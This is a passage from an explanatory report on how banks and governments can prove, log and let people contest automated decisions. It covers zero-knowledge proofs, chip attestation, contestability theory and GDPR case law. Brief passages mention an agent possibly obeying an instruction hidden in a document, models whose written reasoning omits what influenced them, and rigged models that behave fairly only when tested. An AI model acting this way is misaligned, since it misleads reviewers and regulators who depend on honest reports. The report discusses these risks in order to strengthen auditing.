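where g and h are public numbers and r is a secret random number. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Multiplying a commitment to m by a commitment to n gives g^(m+n) × h^(r+s), where s is the second random number. This is a commitment to m + n, so anyone can add the hidden numbers without learning them.

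To avoid decimals, count euros in hundreds and log-odds in thousandths. The formula becomes

log-odds = −850 + 90 × income − 160 × debt payments

The bank publishes commitments A, B and C to the three constants. The applicant's figures are 29 and 9, so the applicant can calculate A × B^29 × C^9. The result is a commitment to −850 + 2,610 − 1,440 = 320, but the applicant can't see the 320.

The bank must still prove that the hidden result is below the threshold, which is 405 in these units. The difference is 85, or 1010101 in binary. The bank commits to each binary digit separately and proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the difference. It does this by answering random challenges that a cheating bank would almost certainly fail. A result above 405 would have made the difference negative, and no short string of binary digits could have represented it.

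A model this small is hard to keep secret anyway. If the bank also tells applicants their exact scores, three applicants whose figures differ enough can compare letters and solve for the three constants. They would learn much less from a yes or no.

#### Random choices

Some agencies use lotteries to allocate things such as visas or school places. An agency that picks its own random seed could try thousands of seeds in private until a favoured person wins, then truthfully prove that it followed the lottery program. To prevent this, the agency can commit to a secret number before the draw and combine it with one that nobody controls, such as the result of dice rolled in public. The agency can't change its number after seeing the dice, and outsiders can't predict the winner from the dice without the agency's number.

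#### Bad rules and false figures

A proof of this kind doesn't show whether the rule is good. Australia's welfare agency could have proved that it spread every claimant's yearly income evenly over the year, even though that averaging was the problem. The manager who profits from refusals could commit to a threshold of 0.65 and prove that every refusal followed from it. The bank would at least have to publish a new commitment on the day the threshold changed, which might prompt a regulator to ask why.

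The proof also does not establish that the inputs are correct. It would show that 900 euros of debt leads to a refusal, but the applicant would still have to show that the right figure is 800.

*Accountable Algorithms* treats procedural regularity as a basis for further investigation, for example into whether a system discriminates. This seems right, because an investigator who tests a bank's rule for discrimination needs to know that the bank used that rule on real applicants and did not write a fairer one for the inspection.

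*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes how a government could use records that officials can't back-date to prove that it had followed secret rules about access to people's encrypted data. This is better than having no check at all, but people still can't argue against a rule they aren't allowed to read, even if they are certain that officials obeyed it.

### Proofs for larger models

The proof for the loan formula would take a computer a fraction of a second. Proofs for larger models are much harder to produce because the prover has to turn every step of the calculation into this kind of arithmetic, including steps, such as comparisons, that are awkward to express that way.

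Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, Wenjie Qu and colleagues' system, zkGPT, proved a run of GPT-2, a far smaller and older model, in under 25 seconds. The same year, the company Polyhedra reported that its zkPyTorch needed about 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

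At 150 seconds per token, proving a refusal letter of 300 tokens would take 12.5 hours. A bank could perhaps accept that for a few disputed cases, but hardly for all 100,000 decisions a year. These times depend heavily on the hardware and may already be out of date. The leading language models are also much larger than the models timed here.

Provers usually round a model's numbers to make the calculation manageable, so the proof covers a slightly different model from the original. The difference rarely matters for a chatbot, but it could change the decision for an applicant close to the threshold. The bank should therefore use the rounded model to make the decision.

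Proving how a vendor trained a model is even harder, because training repeats the calculation over a huge number of examples. In a summary of earlier research, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute writes that doing this with the most compact kind of proof takes a prohibitive amount of computation. The researchers it discusses combined two kinds of proof to reduce the computation, but this made the proof longer.

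A bank whose model is a short, readable formula can avoid nearly all of this expense. If it uses a language model only to copy figures from documents, it can prove that it applied the formula correctly to those figures and let the applicant check them.

### Relying on the chip

Hardware attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof. It relies on processors that can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the bank loads its model, the chip calculates a hash of the program and signs a statement containing that hash with its key. The program can then sign its own outputs. The applicant, or more likely a regulator, compares the hash with the one the bank committed to and checks the signatures.

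In a 2024 test of Nvidia's H100 chips, researchers at the company Phala found that the protected mode reduced performance by less than 7% for typical language-model queries. Attestation is therefore practical for models far too large for a proof.

The disadvantage is that everyone has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the chip. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than 1,000 dollars reads the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems and could use them to forge attestations, including for workloads on Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which limits the risk to a bank from hackers but gives an applicant much less protection against the bank, because the bank may own the machine. Attestation is more convincing if the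 computer is in a data centre that the bank can't enter, run by a company with no stake in the bank's decisions.

### Keeping logs without exposing people

The bank's log contains every applicant's income and debts. Publishing hashes instead of the entries does not automatically keep this information private. If monthly debt payments are whole numbers up to 5,000 euros, anyone can hash all the possible amounts and see which one matches. The bank has to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, as it does for a commitment, and give that number only to people entitled to check the entry.

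The random number also makes deletion possible. The bank can store personal data separately and put only the hashes in the chain. When it no longer needs a person's data, it deletes the data and the random number. The remaining hash reveals nothing useful, and the chain still works. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* includes "accountable deletion" in its design, because an organisation could otherwise use privacy as an excuse to destroy an embarrassing record. At a minimum, the log should show who deleted an entry, when and under what rule.

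### Logs of what an agent did

Suppose the bank prepares loan files with an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Its log shows that it read the payslip, looked up the customer record, recorded 900 euros of debt and finished without opening the bank statement the applicant had supplied. A reviewer can see these steps but not why the agent skipped the statement. It may have judged the statement irrelevant, failed to notice it or followed an instruction hidden in another document.

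The bank could also log the agent's written reasoning. This is worth doing, but the experiments with planted hints showed that models often leave out what influenced them, and a hash chain would not reveal those omissions.

A good log lets a reviewer test possible reasons for an agent's decision. The bank would have to save the state of the task before each important step and what each tool returned, since a database or web page may have changed by the time of the complaint. The reviewer could then restart the agent from the point just before it skipped the bank statement, remove one document at a time, and run it repeatedly. If the agent opens the statement only when a certain letter is missing from the file, the reviewer should read that letter closely.

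## What it takes to show that a decision is wrong

An applicant refused a loan can ask the bank to explain why. They can ask for recourse, meaning what to change so that the next application succeeds. Or they can contest the decision by arguing that the bank got it wrong and should reverse it.

The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that debt payments of 840 euros would have been low enough. As recourse, this is advice to pay off debts that cost 60 euros a month. If the bank's figure of 900 euros is wrong, an applicant who follows the advice pays for the bank's mistake. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that the two usually require information about different features. Someone planning a new application needs to know about things they can change, such as debts, while someone who suspects discrimination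 needs to know about things they can't, such as race. The bank also has less reason to help with a challenge, because it may expose an error the bank would rather hide.

### Wrong about the person or wrong about the data

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define two ways in which a decision can be wrong by the decision maker's own standards. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Let x be the applicant's true features, p(x) the true probability that someone with those features repays, and τ the bank's threshold. A decision is

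- normatively wrong if it does not match y, for example when the bank refuses someone who would have repaid
- epistemically wrong if it does not match what the features warrant, which is approval if p(x) is above τ and refusal otherwise

The bank knows neither y nor p(x). It has only a model's estimate, calculated from recorded features that may themselves be wrong.

A decision can be right in one sense and wrong in the other. Suppose that exactly 58% of people with this applicant's true income and debts repay. With a threshold of 0.60, refusing them is epistemically right, but even a perfect model would be wrong about the 58 of every 100 who would have repaid. The bank accepts this because it counts a bad loan as 1.5 times as costly as a lost customer. An applicant therefore can't get a refusal reversed just by showing that similar people usually repay.

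Nobody can prove in advance that a particular person will repay a loan, so applicants can rarely show that a refusal is normatively wrong. Showing that a decision is wrong is easier when it depends on a past event, such as whether a student cheated in an exam.

### Why explanations are not enough

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. This looks like proof of a mistake, since people expect near-identical applications to get the same answer and larger loans to be harder to get. But it doesn't show which answer is wrong. The tree may have been right to refuse the smaller loan and wrong to approve the larger one. (This was the most extreme case they found, in a tree they had deliberately allowed to overfit.)

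They prove the general point with an artificial example. Each applicant has one feature x between 0 and 1, which is also the true probability that they repay, and the threshold is 0.5. The model estimates 2x for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest, so its estimate rises too fast and then falls when it should keep rising. Two applicants compare their results:

| x | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
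|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 could complain that the model approved someone almost identical. They would be right that the two should get the same answer, but both should be refused. So a counterfactual that conflicts with a sound intuition proves only that the model wrongly decides some case near the one in dispute.

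LIME is even less able to prove that a decision is wrong. For an applicant at 0.60, it would report that a higher x lowers the estimate, which is the wrong direction. The model's estimates there are wrong, but it still correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7.

Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that searches for conditions that are enough to keep the decision the same in nearby cases. For the loan formula, one such anchor is an income of at most 2,950 euros with debt payments of at least 880. An applicant might object that people with large savings should get a loan regardless. According to the theorem, if a sound rule of this kind conflicts with an anchor and the two overlap enough, this proves only that the formula is wrong in some nearby case. This part of the argument is weaker, because the refusal itself is wrong if the rule is sound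 and covers the applicant, and the paper's counterexample uses a person whom the rule does not cover. Still, the applicant could argue from the rule alone, without the anchor.

Explanations can be more useful to someone who knows the facts. An applicant who learns that debt payments of 840 euros would have been low enough, and who already pays less, has found an error in their case. But the bank might have told them about their income instead, which would not have revealed the error. Huang and Grote conclude that letting people check their records is simpler.

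### Wrong data

Suppose the mistake in the loan case is larger than in the earlier examples. The bank has counted a 200-euro monthly debt payment twice, so it has recorded total payments of 900 euros a month instead of 700. With the correct figure, the score is 0.65, and the bank should approve the loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the original refusal was epistemically wrong if the model decides correctly when given the true figures. That is a strong assumption, but the bank can hardly deny it while relying on the model. The argument is weaker if the bank routinely counts debts twice, because the model would then have learned from inflated figures and might be too generous to someone whose figure is correct.

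Proving that the record is wrong may not be enough. If the true payments were 850 euros, the score would be 0.599 and the refusal would stand. The applicant therefore has to see the record, prove the right figure and find out what score the model produces from it.

### When equally good models disagree

Even with correct data, the bank could easily have ended up with a different model, because training involves arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Many models, together called the Rashomon set, would have served the bank about equally well. Suppose the bank trains 100 of them and 46 approve the applicant.

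Freiesleben and colleagues derive a lower bound from this disagreement. Only one decision is epistemically correct for a given set of features. If it is approval, the 54 models that refuse are wrong. If it is refusal, the 46 that approve are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 46% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general,

P(model is wrong about this person) ≥ the smaller of P(model approves) and P(model refuses)

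They present this as a lower bound on the chance that the decision is epistemically wrong, which would be at least 46% for this refusal. But the proof applies only to a model picked before anyone knows its answer. Once the bank's model has refused, the refusal is wrong only if the correct decision is approval, and the proof gives no probability for that. To get 46%, one must also assume that the correct decision is as likely to match any one model's decision as any other's. This is a reasonable guess if nothing favours one model over another, but it also implies a 54% chance that the refusal is right.

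The theorem has conditions of its own:

- The bank's model must be a random pick from the same process as the others. If the bank has good evidence that its model is better, the bound doesn't apply to it.
- The recorded features must be correct. If the bank has counted a debt twice, all 100 models could be wrong together.
- Whoever picks the 100 models must ignore how they treat this applicant. Otherwise the bank could look for models that refuse, and the applicant's lawyer for ones that approve.

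The size of the disagreement matters too. If all the scores lie between 0.58 and 0.62, the true probability is probably close to 0.60, where approving and refusing cost the bank about the same, so the bank could approve the loan at almost no expected loss. If the scores run from 0.30 to 0.90, the bank's data probably contain little about people like this applicant, and it should find out more before deciding.

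*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measured such disagreement for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Singh and Castillo built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, and tested them on 1,881 releases from 2019. Two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed in nearly 70% of cases. Most of the disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. Earlier studies often found more disagreement, including on data from COMPAS. Singh and Castillo suggest that they may have found less because their models had to treat groups similarly and could never lower a person's risk score because of an adverse fact.

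One proposal, described as a built-in appeal, is to give each person the lowest risk score that any model in a set produces. Compared with single scoring models, this policy cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly predicted to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%. But it raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%, although the tool now in use misses 84.3%.

Singh and Castillo justify the policy by the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. That principle doesn't apply easily to loans. A bank that adopted the policy would have to lend to someone whom 99 of 100 models reject, and the more models it trained, the more people it would have to approve.

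The bank could instead stop deciding automatically when its models disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that combining medical models and letting the combined model abstain reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy. A loan officer would then decide the remaining cases, perhaps after seeing one of the scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that researchers have generally not tested whether differences between equally good models affect the decisions people make with them.

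### Facts the model never saw

Suppose 400 of the applicant's 900 euros go towards a car loan that ends next month. The record is correct, and the model may be as good as its two features allow, but neither feature shows when a debt ends. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence if considering it would change the correct decision.

The argument for considering extra facts uses a theorem that extra features never increase the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, as long as the bank uses all the information perfectly. This is true if the bank approves applicants with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but it can fail at the bank's actual threshold of 60%. Suppose 200 applicants each have a 62% chance of repaying. The bank approves them all, and 76 default. A new fact then reveals that 100 of them have a 55% chance and the other 100 have a 69% chance. The bank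 now refuses the weaker group, of whom 55 would have repaid, and approves the stronger one, of whom 31 default. That makes 86 mistakes instead of 76. But if each default costs the bank 1.5 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid, the total cost falls from 114 to 101.5. The argument therefore still holds if the bank measures the cost of its mistakes rather than just counting them.

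The bank has no model that includes the end date of a car loan, so someone has to judge how much that date matters. Applicants also choose what to submit, and may mention that a debt is about to end but leave out that their job is about to end. The bank can ask about both, but this takes staff time.

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that people with a right to contest a government decision must be able to raise any fact relevant to the legal standard. For example, if the law provides medically necessary care, people must be able to prove necessity with facts that the software doesn't consider.

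### Enough evidence for a review

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should reverse a decision. Huang and Grote set a lower standard. They define contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that the decision maker revoke a decision. This information only has to show a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review.

This seems the better standard for the start of a dispute, because the bank holds most of the evidence that would justify a reversal. The applicant who was refused 1,344 but could have borrowed 1,382 has not proved that the refusal was wrong, yet someone should look at the file. The standard can't be too low, though, because most models make errors somewhere, and a bank that had to review every decision with an error nearby might have to review nearly all of them.

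A counterfactual can also help people work out which missing fact to raise. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that his risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. This is reasonable in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But the patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case causes too much iron, so he has good reason to think the model is wrong about him. He would need to know some medicine to make the connection.

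Discrimination can be harder to find when it depends on more than one characteristic. A hiring model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With ten yes-or-no characteristics that a model should not use, there are 1,023 combinations to try. Nobody can predict which of them a person will need, so Huang and Grote would let people choose, with a caseworker's help, a limited number of questions to put to the model.

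### Letting people test the model

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out such a right in detail. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access. They could submit up to 50 altered copies of their application to the version of the model that decided their case. For each copy, they would see the score, its margin of uncertainty and its rank among applicants, but nothing about how the model works.

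In Stewart's invented example, a hiring system gives a 58-year-old engineer a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. A change of outcome like this would be grounds for an appeal, in which the employer would have to justify the difference. A shift of more than 15 percentile points would also be grounds for an appeal, even if the outcome stayed the same. Stewart offers these figures as starting points for regulators.

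The loan applicant would need only one query, because entering 700 euros returns 0.65. Other queries, like counterfactual explanations, show that the model treats two applications differently but not which answer is correct. If the altered feature is one the employer may not use, such as race, the difference alone is grounds for complaint. If one application says "25 years' experience" and the other says "extensive experience", someone has to decide whether the employer is entitled to treat them differently.

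Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, people who had some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people who had none succeeded in 1 of 11. Among those with access, the quality of the explanation they had received made almost no difference. Stewart acknowledges that these figures can't show that access causes success, because lawyers drop cases they can't prove and evidence may be easier to obtain in strong cases. Stewart also classified all the cases alone and, in borderline ones, treated vague claims as a sign of no access. This made weak cases more likely to be counted as lacking access, so the gap is even harder to interpret.

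#### Gaming, copying and privacy

Applicants could use their queries to learn which answers raise their score. Stewart replies that 50 queries can't map a complex model, and that testers have sent matched applications to US landlords since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because the testers weren't looking for a home, while a loan applicant can use what they learn in their next application. As with a published rule, the bank's best protection is to verify the inputs. For fraud detection, where gaming would do the most damage, Stewart would give access only to intermediaries such as licensed representatives.

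Copying a simple model is easier than Stewart suggests. With exact scores, one applicant could work out the loan formula from three queries, just as three applicants could by comparing letters. Fifty queries would reveal any formula of this type with up to 49 features. Returning only approvals and refusals would make copying harder but would also make the queries less useful for finding errors, a trade-off that a bank avoids if it publishes its formula.

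Repeated queries can also reveal sensitive information. Huang and Grote note that the techniques for preventing such leaks work only if the number of queries is limited, which reduces the applicant's chance of finding an error.

The bank might cheat too, by using a fairer model for tests than for real decisions, much as the rigged models that fooled LIME and SHAP behaved fairly only when tested. Stewart proposes surprise tests by regulators, mandatory logs and penalties. If the bank had published a commitment to its model, it could also prove that it used that model for both tests and real decisions.

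Most people would not know what to test. Stewart suggests a standard set of 10 to 15 queries about characteristics such as race, age and disability, along with publicly funded testing services. Without such help, the right would mainly benefit people who already know how these systems work.

### Systems built for challenge

Much of this is easier if the bank plans for challenges before it builds the system. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier research and identified five features of a contestable system and six practices for developing one. They had not yet tested this framework in a real application.

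One feature is a set of built-in safeguards, which could include a second automated system that checks the organisation's decisions and is outside its control. When the two systems disagree, a person would review the case without anyone having to complain first.

Another feature is human review, which Alfrink and colleagues insist must be more than a second reading of the file. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and access to information beyond what the system provided. The reviewer and the applicant must also be able to exchange arguments about the case, including why the bank thinks its decision is a good one.

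They also want people to be able to challenge decisions as a group. If the bank's software counted one applicant's debt twice, it may have done the same to hundreds of others, and correcting only the decision someone complained about would leave the other errors in place. Landau and colleagues similarly advise agencies to treat a high rate of challenges as a possible sign of a flawed system. They want every agency to keep the option of abandoning a system that people can't effectively contest, however much the agency has spent on it. A low rate of challenges is harder to interpret, since many people can't afford a lawyer or don't have time to appeal.

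### Disputes over the rule itself

Applicants who object to wrong data, disagreement among models or missing facts are holding the bank to its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside objections to the standards themselves. By their definition, if the manager who profits from refusals raises the threshold to 0.65, refusing an applicant whose true probability of repaying is 0.62 is epistemically correct.

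Alfrink and colleagues want developers to debate such choices with the people affected before a system goes into use. Where that doesn't happen, the debate may come later and be more hostile. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI, most of them well publicised. They found that people often begin by challenging a harmful decision and go on to challenge the system's design, its use for that purpose or the conduct of the institution behind it. The Dutch benefits algorithm, for example, counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and correcting a parent's file would not have answered the objection to that rule.

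Institutions often defend the rule by praising the system. When UK students protested in 2020 against an algorithm that graded their A-levels, the exams that decide university places, the prime minister called the algorithm "robust". The government dropped it that year. Pi and colleagues attribute this partly to the immediate harm and the availability of an alternative. Arkansas officials said an algorithm that allocated home care was more objective than human assessors, and pointed to people whose hours had increased. Nearly half of the recipients had their hours cut substantially, and the state eventually abandoned the system after lawsuits and public protest.

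In Idaho, the state claimed that its formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret. The people affected could not challenge a formula they had not seen, so they argued that the state had not given them a meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. Their argument led a court to order a replacement in 2017, but fourteen years into the dispute the state had still not fully introduced it.

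## Legal rights to reasons and appeal

The refused loan applicant has legal rights against the bank, but no single law contains them all. Which rights apply depends on the country and often on whether a person took part in the decision. In the EU, most come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018.

### Seeing and correcting the record

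Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, and Article 16 entitles them to have mistakes in it corrected. Both apply whether a person or a program made the decision, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. The loan applicant could use Article 15 to find out that the bank had recorded debt payments of 900 euros, then send a bank statement showing 800.

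Neither right requires the bank to reconsider the loan. The bank could correct the figure and let the refusal stand, even though the corrected score of 0.62 is above the threshold. The applicant could apply again, but that would be too late for someone who already needed the money.

### Decisions taken solely by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. European regulators, such as the ICO, count human involvement only if it is more than "a token review".

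Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank that refuses loans automatically would probably rely on the contract exception, so it would have to offer all three. Article 22 doesn't specify what evidence should be enough for a challenge to succeed, and the bank judges the challenge first. An applicant whose challenge doesn't succeed can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

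#### When a score is already a decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency and make the final decision themselves, so it was unclear which of them had to comply with Article 22. The case that settled this began when a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how its method worked, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

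The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). Its reasoning was roughly this:

1. "Decision" is a broad term that can include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
2. SCHUFA calculated that probability automatically.
3. If the lender "draws strongly" on the score, so that a poor one almost always leads to a refusal, the score itself significantly affects the applicant.
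4. If only the lender's step counted, people would lose protection, because the agency would owe them no explanation and the lender would not have the information to give one.

Suppose a vendor calculates the loan applicant's score of 0.58 and a loan officer then reads the file. The vendor is probably making automated decisions if officers refuse 99 of every 100 applicants who score below 0.60, but probably not if they approve a third of them. The Court set no percentage, so the outcome of such a case could depend on records of how often officers depart from the score.

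#### What the explanation must contain

For automated decisions, Article 15 also requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court interpreted this phrase in February 2025 (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer wanted to know why.

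The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

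By this standard, the bank could not cite a short employment history that its model never considers. The formula with its three constants would also fail. A letter would be much more likely to pass if it said that the bank compared income with debt payments and would have approved the loan had the payments been 840 euros instead of 900. The bank could still choose the counterfactual that suits it best, so the applicant should also ask for every figure the bank used.

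A company can't refuse to answer just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. Eric Loomis had no such procedure when he wanted to challenge the weights in COMPAS. In May 2025, according to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that in November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores.

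In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal would let an organisation fully automate a decision even where a person could have made it. The parts of the reform package that don't concern the AI Act are still going through the legislature. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the consultancy usd expects agreement on them in the first half of 2027.

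### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

If a loan officer seriously considers the score before refusing the loan, Article 22 probably no longer applies, but Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* could. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, whether or not a person is involved. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

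Article 86 gives a right to an explanation but not to a new decision. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that explanations from post-hoc methods will be worth much, and would therefore allow fully automated decisions only with interpretable models. He would also ban fully automated decisions that depend on predicting people's choices, such as whether a borrower will default. That ban would rule out even the readable loan formula, even though a loan officer who replaced it would also have to predict who will repay.

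#### Which duties apply now

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out the changes, the most relevant of which are these:

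| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

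The postponed duties include keeping logs and telling people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not postpone Article 86, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system yet and owes no explanation. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring.

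The amending law also exempts high-risk systems from the Act if they are already in use when the classification rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. This seems to exclude the bank's present system from Article 86 until the bank makes such a change. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. For now, an applicant in the EU should rely on the GDPR.

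### The UK's safeguards and their gap

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have generally been free to make significant decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, lists the safeguards in the new Article 22C, which include the right to:

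- receive information about the decision
- make representations
- obtain human intervention
- contest the decision

None of these applies if a person was meaningfully involved, even if the machine's advice largely determined the result. People turned down by an official who followed a risk score can therefore have fewer rights than people turned down on the score alone. This difference would make sense if human involvement reliably protected people, but an official may have good career reasons never to go against the score.

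Huq argues that an older rule of public law partly fills the gap. A minister must take reasonable steps to get the information a decision requires. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with a plan to abolish its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils for those schools in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him because he had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers.

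Huq thinks an official who relies heavily on an AI system must inquire into the facts of the case and also into whether the system is suitable and reliable. This duty would be useful but hard to enforce. Courts largely let the authority decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether that standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can be, because the more officials rely on a system, the more important information about it becomes to a rational decision.

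The duty applies only to public authorities, so it wouldn't help someone refused a loan by a bank. If a loan officer seriously considered the file, a UK applicant still has the right to see and correct their personal data, but doesn't get the safeguards in Article 22C.

### California and US credit law

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and lending. Businesses must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how they used it, and in many cases let people opt out. As in the UK, human involvement can take a decision outside the rules, because they apply only to technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. Many bank loans will also fall outside the rules, because California's privacy law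 exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

An older US federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, whether a person or a model made the decision. This requirement is simpler than the European rules and covers more refusals, but it doesn't give applicants a right to appeal.

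### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the largest penalty for breaking the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The fine was for incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it detected signs of possible fraud, such as apparent detours to raise the fare. It also blocked drivers whose customers rated them poorly.

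The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through a human rights organisation. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber's European headquarters are there. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority reasoned that no person had taken part in the deactivations and that the deactivations significantly affected drivers, who could not earn money through Uber while blocked. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The Dutch authority says Uber has since stopped the violations.

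Uber disputes part of this account. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports for Reuters that the authority found some permanent deactivations for low ratings were automatic, while Uber says none ever were. Uber also says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, though even a brief suspension can matter to someone who depends on a day's fares. It calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud.

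The authority based the amount on Uber's turnover, which was about 44.5 billion euros in 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that, and the legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had made a final decision. Courts often reduce or annul large fines on appeal. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found that close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under challenge.

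The drivers complained in 2020, so the decision took about six years. The fine doesn't compensate them. PersonalData.io, a digital rights group that helped them, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

### The South African grant

In the Uber case, a person could lawfully have reached the same result from the same ratings. A South African case instead challenged the test the machine applied. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. The grant pays 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month.

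New regulations in April 2022 allowed only online applications and made the results of automated checks final in many cases. The system looked at applicants' bank accounts and searched government databases for signs of income. One criterion was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit, which could be a loan or money held for someone else. Applicants could appeal, but only online.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million when the grant began to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government had estimated the target group at 18.3 million people. A test that treats borrowed money as income will certainly lead to some wrong refusals, but the fall alone doesn't show how many.

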